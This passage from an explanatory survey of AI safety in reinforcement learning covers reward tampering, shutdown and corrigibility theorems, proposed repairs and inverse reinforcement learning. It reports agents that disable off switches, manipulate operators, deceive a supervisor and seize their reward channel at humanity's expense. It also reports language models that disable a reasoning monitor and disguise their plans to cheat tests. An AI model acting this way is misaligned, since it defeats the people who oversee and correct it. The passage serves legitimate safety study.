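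The two cases need different repairs. To protect the reward function, designers can have the agent judge every plan by the function it has now. The agent then gains nothing extra by changing the function later, because the current one scores that plan too. (Such an agent may still avoid the user who would correct it.) This repair doesn't stop the agent from fooling itself with pictures, because the current function also rewards apparent diamonds. For that, Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the latest image. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens can still believe that there is no diamond behind the picture. But this works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is really going.

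Under stated assumptions, these repairs remove the incentive to tamper however capable the agent becomes, which is a stronger guarantee than encryption or a locked room can offer. But they do not fix a bad reward function, so a vacuum robot with all of these protections would still dump its dirt and clean it up again.

### Would an advanced agent tamper by default?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably intervene in how its reward is provided. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter illustrate the idea with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera shows the number to the agent, which tries to maximise it. The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. People meant the reward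 to be the number on the box, but the agent's experience supports equally well the hypothesis that the reward is the number the camera sees.

The argument has six premises:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment. It will therefore consider that reward might follow the camera.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
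3. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little, whichever is true. The agent could put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. This includes gaining lasting control of the camera.
6. An advanced agent can beat weaker opponents, such as people trying to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

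The first four premises imply that the agent runs the test. It finds that its reward matches the paper, drops the box hypothesis, and starts maximising what the camera sees. The last two imply that it can keep people from interfering. Cohen and Hutter add that more energy could always reduce the remaining risks to the camera, such as asteroids, so the agent would never have enough. They conclude that people would have no energy left to live on.

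The value of the test to the agent depends on γ. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6 and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 1% chance. If that hypothesis is true, holding up a card that reads 1 adds 0.4 to the reward at every step, for a total gain of 0.4/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, the total is 40, so the expected gain is 0.4. With γ at 0.5, the total is 0.8 and the expected gain is only 0.008. If running the test means losing 0.1 in reward, only the far-sighted agent, with γ at 0.99, runs it. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness as one way to avoid the problem, but it sacrifices long-term planning, which is much of what people want from a general-purpose system.

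The third premise looks doubtful for narrow systems. A program that has only encountered chess positions is unlikely to model the computer that records its wins. The premise is much more plausible for a system that works in offices and has learned what cameras are.

A more basic objection is that a trained system may not be trying to maximise reward at all. Many people avoid addictive drugs because they know how rewarding the drugs would be and don't want to become addicted. A trained system might similarly pursue things that accompanied reward in training, and so not try to run the test. This objection is weaker for a system that has to learn from its rewards what counts as success, such as a program that is repeatedly given unfamiliar video games. Such a program can hardly do well without closely tracking where its rewards come from. The argument therefore seems strong as a claim about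 the ideal agent in the formulation, but much less certain as a prediction about any particular trained system.

### Rewards that users adjust

David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a more flexible kind of reward in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable events in the world. If a user asks for help getting fit, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. While the agent learns to maximise this reward, a second learning process would use the user's feedback to adjust the combination and make the user more satisfied. If the agent's methods started to alarm people, the reward would change in response.

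This approach drops the standard formulation's assumptions that the objective is complete at the start and that it stays fixed. A small amount of user feedback could also guide a great deal of learning.

But feedback can only select among the available rewards. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a hundred measurements. A very capable agent could raise the step count by fastening the user's tracker to a machine, or by forcing the user to walk. If sleep had more weight, the agent might sedate the user. If maximizing the reward would be disastrous under every choice of weights, a clever procedure for choosing them does not help. Nobody has shown that every choice would be disastrous, but Silver and Sutton's sketch gives no reason to think that a safe choice exists.

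The user's satisfaction is also a measurement. An agent can raise it by being useful, but also by flattering users, hiding bad news or putting pressure on them. Replacing the user with a trained model that judges the agent's behaviour creates a similar problem, because a model can be excellent on ordinary cases and still fail against an opponent that has practised on it. In 2022 researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by luring it into blunders, not by playing good Go.

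The same concern applies to any general-purpose AI that chooses its actions mainly through reinforcement learning and search. If its reward gives no weight to people's welfare for its own sake, it will cooperate with them only as long as this increases its reward. Laws and markets can make cooperation rewarding, but they may stop doing so once such systems can manage without people. Having many goals instead of one doesn't help unless concern for people is among them. Humans are some evidence that the problem can be solved, since on one view the brain also learns by reinforcement and most people are not ruthless. But nobody knows how to write the drives behind human compassion as a reward function. The concern applies less directly to language models, which get much of their behaviour from imitating human text.

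### Correcting faults as they appear

The natural reply is that designers can watch what the agent does and fix the reward when something goes wrong, as they always have, so they do not have to get it right the first time. A graduate student once used simulated evolution to produce a program that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. It learned to place its moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed, so it won by default. That did no harm, and a programmer can easily forbid such moves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also supports the reply, because people in it can do better by updating an incomplete objective over time than by setting it once at the start.

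Russell points out that in stories about a genie who grants three wishes, the last wish is always to undo the first two. Correcting a mistaken reward similarly depends on noticing the mistake while people can still undo it.

Marklund and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on catastrophe, describe a case where nobody would notice the problem in time. A coding agent manages an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. Its measured performance improves until there is a catastrophic blackout. Designers could rule out this failure once they had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude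 them all in advance.

The paper supports this with a theorem about how much information a safe reward must contain:

bits required ≥ (1/p) × D(v‖q)

Here p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. In the simplest case, where every outcome is either safe or unsafe, q is the share of safe outcomes and v is the chance of safety the designers require. D measures how far v is from q. The first factor is large because designers cannot know which outcomes will be achievable, so the reward has to identify many safe alternatives.

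The bound depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If p is one in a million, one outcome in a thousand is safe and the designers require a 50% chance of safety, D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a small file. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their basic theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Human wishes are more systematic. "No blackouts" excludes an enormous number of outcomes in two words, at least for an agent that understands what the words cover.

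More importantly, the theorem concerns a reward that designers choose without knowing the particular environment. Corrections they make after watching the agent contain information about that environment, so the theorem does not rule out success by repeated correction. It does give designers reason to expect that they will need many corrections, and any one of them could come too late.

Limiting how hard the agent optimises would give designers more time. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a reward containing very little information about what people want can improve on doing nothing useful, if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to a harmless baseline policy. The result requires that some of the baseline policies are better than others. In the earlier table, this corresponds to stopping near an even split between cleaning and care. The theorem shows that a suitable reward and a suitable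 limit exist, but it does not show where to set the limit. A tighter limit also gives up more of what a capable agent could do for designers.

Repeated correction works best when failures are visible, reversible and minor, as they were in tic-tac-toe. Each of these conditions is harder to meet as agents become more capable. A more capable agent can also predict the corrections, and a change that people consider a repair will often reduce the reward the agent expects under its current reward function.

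## Why would a reward maximiser resist correction?

Suppose an agent is certain of its reward. Finishing its task is worth 10 and being off is worth 0, and there is a 30% chance that people will shut it down before it finishes. It can leave the off switch alone, or it can disable the switch at a cost of 1. Its expected returns are:

leave the switch: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

disable the switch: 10 − 1 = 9

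The agent disables its off switch because it can't finish the task while switched off. The reward includes no term for survival, and the agent doesn't need to fear death or be hostile to people to act this way.

An agent has more reason to resist shutdown the more it values future reward. If it earns 1 at every step forever, its future reward is worth 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. To remove a 30% risk of shutdown, it would give up to 3 units of reward in the first case and up to 30 in the second. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves a general result of this kind, that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate their shutdown buttons.

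The same reasoning applies when people want to change the objective. Suppose Wiener's bottle factory has a controller that maximises the number of bottles, and the owner wants it to count only bottles sold. The controller would make fewer bottles under the new reward, so accepting the change scores worse under its current one. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that the problem remains even if the agent understands its programmers' mistake. An agent that maximises U and learns that they meant U* still ranks outcomes by U, which gives it a reason to hide the difference from them.

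Designers could add a penalty for disabling the switch. With a penalty of 5, disabling it is worth only 4. But if the agent can talk the operator out of pressing the switch, and doing so reduces its reward by only 1, that option is still worth 9. Each penalty blocks one route, but the agent still gains 2 by finding another. Soares and colleagues consider it a mistake to build a system that searches for ways around its programmers, even if the programmers expect the search to fail.

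### Paying for shutdown

Designers could instead remove the motive by rewarding the agent for shutting down. Suppose it receives a reward of c whenever it shuts down, and it can press its own switch without a penalty. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 7 + 0.3c, and pressing it is worth c.

| Payment | Leave | Disable | Press | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | 0 | Disables the switch |
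| 5 | 8.5 | 9 | 5 | Disables the switch |
| 8 | 9.4 | 9 | 8 | Leaves it alone |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | Is indifferent between leaving and pressing |
| 12 | 10.6 | 9 | 12 | Presses it |

Compensating the agent for shutdown with a reward between about 6.7 and 10 works, but only because disabling the switch loses it a fair amount of reward. If it lost 0.1 instead of 1, the compensation would have to be between about 9.7 and 10. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to prevent shutdown when the compensation is too low and to cause it when the compensation is too high. In the second case, an agent that can't reach the switch might do something harmful so that people press it.

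In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose deliberately making an AI prefer shutdown to continued operation. An AI whose goal is to shut down would press its own shutdown button as soon as it escaped human control, so the goal would work as a tripwire. They argue that the incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button is not so serious a problem. But an AI that shuts itself down immediately does no work, so designers would have to keep the button out of its reach, and the AI would then have a reason to manipulate people.

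The right payment also changes as the agent's prospects change. If the agent finds a tool that makes the task worth 20, a payment of 10 is too low. Utility indifference is a method for adjusting the payment automatically. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced it with a scenario in which someone holds a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator unless it is indifferent to the explosion.

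In Soares and colleagues' version, U_N is the ordinary utility of the task and U_S is a utility that favours shutting down. The agent takes an action a, people press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It maximises:

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

The first term of f gives the agent the utility it would have got by continuing. The second cancels the utility it expects from shutdown. Its expected utility is then the same whether or not anybody presses the button, so it won't sacrifice any utility to change the odds of a press. Once somebody has pressed the button, f is a constant, and the agent does best by shutting down.

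Soares and colleagues want five things from such an agent. It should shut down when people press the button, not prevent them from pressing it, not cause them to press it, build only successors that also obey it, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. Indifference makes the agent obey the button, but doesn't make it build successors that do. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and a minute's extra work would make the machines halt when somebody presses the button. Leaving out that feature might reduce U_S enormously, but f compensates the agent for the whole loss, so it won't spend the extra minute.

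The second failure is that the agent gains by having the button pressed when its luck is bad. Suppose the task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of the task, given no press, is 10. The formula also gives the agent 10 when the button is pressed, so the agent builds the arm. For the same reason, it would remove a device that shut it down after heads.

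Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix the second failure. They consider the first harder to fix because compensation is central to the method. They also note that U_S is difficult to write. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people if it let go of its machines at once, but if it had to make everything safe first, it might keep working for days.

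### Learners that ignore the switch

These calculations assume an agent that knows the consequences of each choice. A learning agent has to discover them, and what it discovers depends on its algorithm. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

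Orseau and Armstrong treat the interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, instead of an event in its environment. An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether it does so can depend on one term in the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

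Q-learning: r + γ × (the value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the value of the next action the agent actually takes)

If a person overrides an agent's next action, Sarsa counts the override when it estimates the value of the current action, but Q-learning doesn't. Suppose γ is 0.5 and an agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying in one room, or 1 per step by going back and forth to another. In the second room, people override the agent at least half the time, and it earns nothing on the steps they override. Staying is worth 1.8, while going is worth 2 if overrides are ignored and at most 1.75 if they are counted. Q-learning therefore learns to go to the second room, but Sarsa learns to avoid it because people interrupt the agent there.

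A small change also makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The modified version updates its estimates using the action it would have chosen if it hadn't been interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of the property for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. These guarantees hold only if people don't interrupt so often early on that the agent can't explore. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the property extends to policy search, which adjusts a policy directly to raise its total reward.

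*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested one such method, evolution strategies. The paper extends the MDP with a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, this equals the policy's probability of choosing a, but overrides can make the two differ.

They ran four learners in three small environments. In the first, the agent could disable an off switch on its way to a goal. In the second, it could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions would then be random. In the third, it chose between a simulated task and a real one. Honest work earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and cheating earned 1 more in each. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy cheated there, the supervisor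 aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3.

| Learner | Disables the switch | Drinks the whisky | With a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Cheats everywhere and gets caught |
| Modified Sarsa | No | Yes | Cheats everywhere and gets caught |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Picks the simulation and cheats there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Is honest in the simulation, then cheats in reality |

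Only evolution strategies maximised the reward in the supervised task, and it did so by deceiving the supervisor. Q-learning earned less, but Langlois and Everitt regard it as arguably preferable because it makes the fault in the reward obvious. The whisky column shows that a learner that does not account for people changing its actions also does not account for damage that changes them. To get the right behaviour in both cases, designers must decide in advance which changes the learner should treat as part of the world.

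A reward maximiser therefore resists correction because it maximises reward in an environment that includes the off switch. Q-learning avoids this by solving a different problem, in which nobody overrides the agent. Hudson (2026) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that Orseau and Armstrong's approach needs a description of the world that leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals. A general-purpose system that makes plans around people will probably have learned that they can switch it off.

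### The shutdown theorem

Thornley proves that the problem does not depend on learning, or even on reward. The theorem concerns an agent that has preferences between possible histories and between gambles over them. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, in which case somebody presses it with probability g. It can also lower that probability to f or raise it to h. In Thorstad's presentation, there are six assumptions:

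- Menu-independence: the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Transitivity: the same axiom that a scalar reward requires.
- Monotonicity: a higher chance of a better prospect is better.
- Indifference to shifted probability: moving probability between prospects the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- Backward induction: the agent predicts what it would do later and uses that to judge what to do now.
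- Indifference to attempted manipulation: the agent does not care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.

Let U be what the agent expects if the button stays unpressed, and P what it expects if somebody presses it. The options are then gambles between the same two prospects:

prevent: f × P + (1 − f) × U

leave: g × P + (1 − g) × U

press: h × P + (1 − h) × U

Since f is less than g and g is less than h, an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers U to P, and to cause it if it prefers P to U. In the example with a task worth 10, U is better when the reward for shutdown is below 10, and P is better when it is above 10. If interference carries no penalty, there is no safe range between the two.

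The first five assumptions are weaker than the axioms behind a scalar reward. They don't require the agent to compare every pair of outcomes, and they include only a weak form of independence. Replacing reward with another orderly set of preferences therefore isn't enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

The sixth assumption is more open to dispute. An agent could dislike interfering with its button, and a reward function can include such a dislike. But the dislike would have to cover everything that amounts to interference, including honest-looking persuasion, and Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train. The theorem also applies only if the agent has a preference between U and P. Without one, the theorem implies nothing about what the agent will do, and Thornley's own proposed repair relies on this.

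### A no-go result for scalar reward

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no single scalar reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across a certain class of environments. Each environment is a partially observable MDP with three special features:

- an action OFF, after which the agent earns 0 forever;
- an action REWIRE, which replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward;
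- catastrophic states that people want to avoid but that the reward function scores above zero.

In the proof, the agent does not choose OFF if continuing is worth more than 0. If genuine rewards are at most 1 per step and γ is 0.9, earning them is worth at most 10, while REWIRE is worth more than 20, so the agent rewires its reward. If a valuable enough resource lies behind a catastrophic state, the agent passes through that state to get it.

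The conclusion depends almost entirely on these features. Fixing the value of OFF at 0 rules out rewarding the agent for shutdown. Only an agent that values whatever reward it will later receive has a reason to choose REWIRE. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function, as in Everitt and colleagues' repair for reward tampering, would not count the gain. The third feature assumes that the reward is wrong about catastrophes. The step about OFF also leaves out requests from people. A reward could make continuing after a request worth less than 0, and the agent would then choose OFF when asked, but it would have a reason to stop people from asking.

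Nayebi's proposition therefore proves that ordinary reward maximisation fails in environments with these traps, which is a narrower result about scalar reward than its wording suggests. Thornley's theorem is more useful because its assumptions are about the agent's preferences, so designers can see which preferences they might change.

### Would an agent refuse a request?

Thorstad accepts the shutdown theorem but denies that it shows catastrophes would be hard to stop. He is concerned with shutdown requests made when an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He also drops the requirement that the agent never cause its own shutdown, since people might be glad if it did in such a case.

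Thorstad's main reply distinguishes conditional from unconditional preferences. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it, but if he tells the dog to drop it, the dog would rather drop it. Thornley's theorem describes an agent's preferences before anyone has made a request. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may request shutdown, and argues that the request changes two things.

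A person's request to stop changes the agent's beliefs, because the person's alarm is evidence that carrying on could have terrible results. (This is the idea behind the off-switch game, in which an AI is uncertain what people want.) The request also changes the histories that the agent is comparing. The agent may not care whether a button is pressed or blocked in the abstract, but blocking the button after a person has asked it to stop is disobedience. An agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent to that, so the sixth assumption fails.

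Neither change helps much with an agent that is certain of a reward that leaves people out. Such an agent may take a request as evidence that its plan will fail by its own standards, but not that its standards are wrong. Thorstad replies that the agent's indifference to people is then an extra premise that needs defending. Thornley argues that creating agents that always do what we want would be hard, but an agent can fall well short of that and still avoid causing a catastrophe when emphatically warned.

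A reward maximiser that obeys every request to stop may still have a reason to prevent one. Suppose an agent's reward is 10 for finishing its task if nobody objects, −5 for continuing after an objection, and 0 for stopping. It stops whenever it is asked, because 0 is better than −5. But before anyone asks, it prefers a future in which nobody does, because 10 is better than 0. It therefore has a reason to keep its operator busy or to work where nobody is looking. Thorstad's added step lets the person speak before the agent can interfere, but a capable agent may act before then.

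He finds missing premises in the other arguments too. The usual informal argument is that survival helps with almost any goal, so almost any agent will pursue it. But an agent may have many goals, including some that conflict with survival, and the argument needs assumptions about how the agent weighs them. An existential catastrophe would also set back many goals, so causing one to avoid being switched off makes sense only if the agent's other goals outweigh that loss.

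Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. When an agent meets a new situation with many options, few of those functions favour shutting down. Thorstad thinks this assumption is a poor model of learning. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never seen one.

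He accepts that some current models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but thinks these experiments are too few, too far from catastrophe and too sensitive to the wording of instructions to support a general conclusion.

Thorstad's and Thornley's positions are mostly compatible here. The theorem describes what follows if an agent prefers to continue and doesn't mind interfering, and Thorstad is right that it doesn't show how common such agents will be. In the standard formulation, though, those conditions are easy to meet. If a designer rewards only the task, the solution usually includes protecting the switch. Thorstad also argues that the proposed repairs reduce performance, so it matters how likely the danger is.

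### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi's fix splits the reward into five components, ranked in this order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on lower-ranked components can make up for disobedience.

For example, suppose the task component ranges from −1 to 1 and any side effect incurs the full penalty of 1. Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting for approval scores +1 on deference and acting without it scores −1, a difference of 14 after weighting. The agent could gain at most 13 by acting without approval (8 from truthfulness, 3 from avoiding side effects and 2 from the task), so it waits.

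This weighted sum is still a single number. It does better because it rewards deference directly, which the task rewards in the no-go result did not. The setting is also easier, since the game in which Nayebi proves the guarantee has no action like REWIRE.

A drawback is that the agent always asks for approval before acting, however trivial the action, which would remove much of the benefit of automation. The value of that approval also depends on the overseer's judgment. In one of Nayebi's examples, an action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1. A corrigible agent asks permission, a careless overseer says yes to everything, and the result is −2 instead of −1.

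The guarantee is harder to maintain over many steps, because disobeying now might increase rewards later. Choosing larger weights is enough only if the discount factor γ is below 1/3, or lower still when side effects incur smaller penalties. At 1/3, a reward ten steps away counts for less than one fifty-thousandth as much as an immediate one. For higher values of γ, Nayebi relies on clipping the rewards. Designers also have to learn the five components accurately, so they can still misspecify the reward by defining truth, deference or side effects wrongly. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever break the rules, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

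*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes removing the competing task altogether. The system's only goal would be to keep a designated person able to understand, correct and control it, and it would carry out tasks because following instructions is part of that goal. The paper sets out a research programme but has no results yet. A drawback is that the system could be trained to follow harmful instructions. In one of the paper's training examples, an agent fails if it refuses to write Holocaust denial. To limit misuse, Potham and Harms want certification, audits and legal liability for the people in charge, plus technical limits on some harmful actions.

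### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson takes a more surprising route, giving the agent a free and reliable way to refuse shutdown and then rewarding it for not using it. If refusing costs nothing, the agent has no reason to pay for any other way of staying on. The new reward for an action is the long-run value that the original goal would assign to it if the agent refused all updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them:

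new reward = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ, if the agent accepts updates

new reward = Q(s, a, refuse), if it refuses

With δ at 0.1, the agent with a task worth 10 faces these choices:

| Action | Value under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the switch, accept shutdown | 7 | 10.1 |
| Disable the switch, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

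The agent leaves the switch alone and accepts shutdown. It gets the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not anybody asks, so it has no reason to provoke a request. It also has to maximise only its immediate reward, with γ at 0, because otherwise it would want to stay on to collect more such rewards. It can still pursue long-term plans, since each immediate reward includes a forecast of the distant future. Hudson proves that, under stated conditions, the agent performs as well as one with the original goal until somebody requests an update.

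Two tests used simple grids. In the first, an agent had to accept an authorised shutdown signal and disable an unauthorised one. Agents trained with the transformation usually did this. Agents trained in the standard way almost never did, and neither did agents that received extra reward for updates or could not refuse authorised ones. In the second test, agents picked fruit and could receive an update that changed which fruit they picked. Agents trained with the transformation again came closest to the intended behaviour, though agents given a large reward for accepting updates did nearly as well.

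Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the instructions mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal instead, the models disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, which is expected because the method makes a bad goal correctable without making it good. Hudson changed only the prompt, so the experiment shows that models can follow a description of the transformed goal but doesn't show that training would instil it.

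The transformation has drawbacks that the performance theorem doesn't cover. Designers have to build a working way to refuse shutdown, and the agent sometimes has to use it during training to learn the value of refusing. Interfering with the switch must reduce the agent's reward at least slightly, or the agent will be indifferent to doing it. To extend the transformation to successor agents, designers need to know which actions would create an uncorrectable one. As with utility indifference and safe interruptibility, the agent values each plan as if nobody will stop it, so it has no reason to prefer a plan that is safe to abandon halfway.

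### Having no preference about lifespan

Thornley's fix relies on the gap in the shutdown theorem. The agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. For example, it prefers collecting five coins before shutdown at step 10 to collecting four, but it has no preference between either of these and collecting a hundred coins before shutdown at step 50.

Having no preference between two options differs from being indifferent between them. An agent indifferent between shutting down with a reward of 10 and continuing with a reward of 10 will choose shutdown if somebody adds 1 to its reward, so the compensating rewards in utility indifference have to be exact. An agent with no preference between the two still has none after the addition. A scalar reward can't represent this, so the proposal gives up the completeness axiom. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences,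 and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for abandoning completeness, and for ranking utilities so that no amount of a lower one can outweigh a higher one.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, have trained agents in small grids to behave this way. Their training reward encourages an agent to choose at random between short and long trajectories, and to collect as many coins as possible whichever length it chooses. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

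Thorstad objects that the second score omits a loss. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short episode, or press a button that extends the episode and collect 1,000. An ordinary agent presses the button. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 500.5 coins, but still gets a perfect score because it collects as many coins as possible for each episode length. The loss grows without limit as the number of coins in the long episode increases. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

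The repair is meant to cause some of this loss, since designers wanted to avoid an agent that always gives something up to run longer. But an agent also has to keep running to do legitimate work. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a robot with no preference about how long it runs has no clear reason to recharge.

Hudson adds that the method doesn't fully secure correction either. The agent considers each possible length as if it were certain, so even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command can influence its plans as much as a guarantee would.

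## Can an AI infer the objective from human behaviour?

The repairs in the previous section change how an agent responds to correction, but somebody still has to supply the reward for its task. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an attempt to infer that reward from human behaviour by looking for one that the behaviour would maximise.

In 1998, Russell posed the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour, and he and Andrew Ng published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The approach is appealing partly because people can often demonstrate things they can't specify. For example, Parr (2024) asks in *Learning From Observing Behavior* what you are optimising when you ride a bicycle. A reward also usually describes a task more briefly than a full policy does, and it may carry over to situations that nobody has demonstrated.

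### Rewards that explain the behaviour

Suppose a person at home can be in the kitchen or the study, and can stay or switch rooms at each step. They always go to the kitchen and stay there. If the reward depends only on the state, their policy π is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every alternative action a:

E[V(s′) | s, π(s)] ≥ E[V(s′) | s, a]

Here s′ is the next state, and V is the return the person gets from each state by following π. The constraint means that no single departure from the policy puts the person in a better position on average.

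If a step in the kitchen has reward k and a step in the study has reward d, the difference between V(kitchen) and V(study) is k − d, so the constraint reduces to k ≥ d. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, but so do 100 and 99, −1 and −50, or 0 and 0. Rewards of 0 and 0 would mean that the person cares about nothing and is in the kitchen by chance. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the constraints in every problem, because it makes all policies equally good.

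Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. To stop the margin from growing indefinitely, the program limits the size of the rewards and penalises large ones. If the limit is 1 and the penalty is small, the answer for the kitchen example is k = 1 and d = −1. This rules out zero rewards, but it also implies that the person loves the kitchen and hates the study as strongly as the limit allows, which nothing in their behaviour supports.

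Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid having to choose. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, these might be speed, time spent in each lane, and collisions. The expected return of a policy is then

w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + w₃μ₃ + …

where each w is an unknown weight and each μ is the expected discounted total of one feature. If an AI drives so that its totals match the expert's, it gets the same return as the expert whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm gets close to the expert's performance in a small number of iterations, even though it may never recover the expert's reward.

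Matching totals is enough for copying a driver. If the expert never uses the left lane, the AI doesn't need to know whether the expert would mind using it. But people want a general-purpose system to do things that nobody has shown it, and matching totals gives no guidance on how to do them.

### The noisily rational person

Perfect optimality is also a poor description of people. Programs now beat every human at chess, so an observer who assumed that people play optimally would have to conclude that the losers didn't want to win. Most later methods instead assume a noisily rational human, who picks better actions more often:

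P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows their choices approach optimal ones.

Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, uses this formula to update a probability distribution over rewards. Suppose a person can go left or right. If they want coffee, left is worth 2 and right is worth 0. If they want tea, left is worth 0 and right is worth 1. An AI starts with even odds between coffee and tea, sets β to 1, and sees the person go left.

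P(left | coffee) = e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88

P(left | tea) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) ≈ 0.27

P(coffee | left) = 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) ≈ 0.77

The AI now thinks coffee is likely but has not ruled out tea. How much its belief changes depends on β. When β is 0.1, the person's choice is nearly random, and the probability the AI assigns to coffee rises only to 0.54. When β is 3, it rises to 0.95.

The formula treats errors as independent, but many human errors repeat. Suppose the person wants tea but turns left each morning out of habit, because the tea used to be there. After ten mornings, the formula gives odds of about 140,000 to 1 that the person wants coffee. More data of this kind makes the AI more confident in the wrong answer.

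Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008, derives a similar formula in a different way. It selects the most random of the many policies that match the person's feature totals, to avoid assuming anything the data don't require. In the resulting model, the value of an action accounts for noise in the person's later choices too. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the method's uses. The method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took in data held back from training. Google Maps researchers applied IRL to 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

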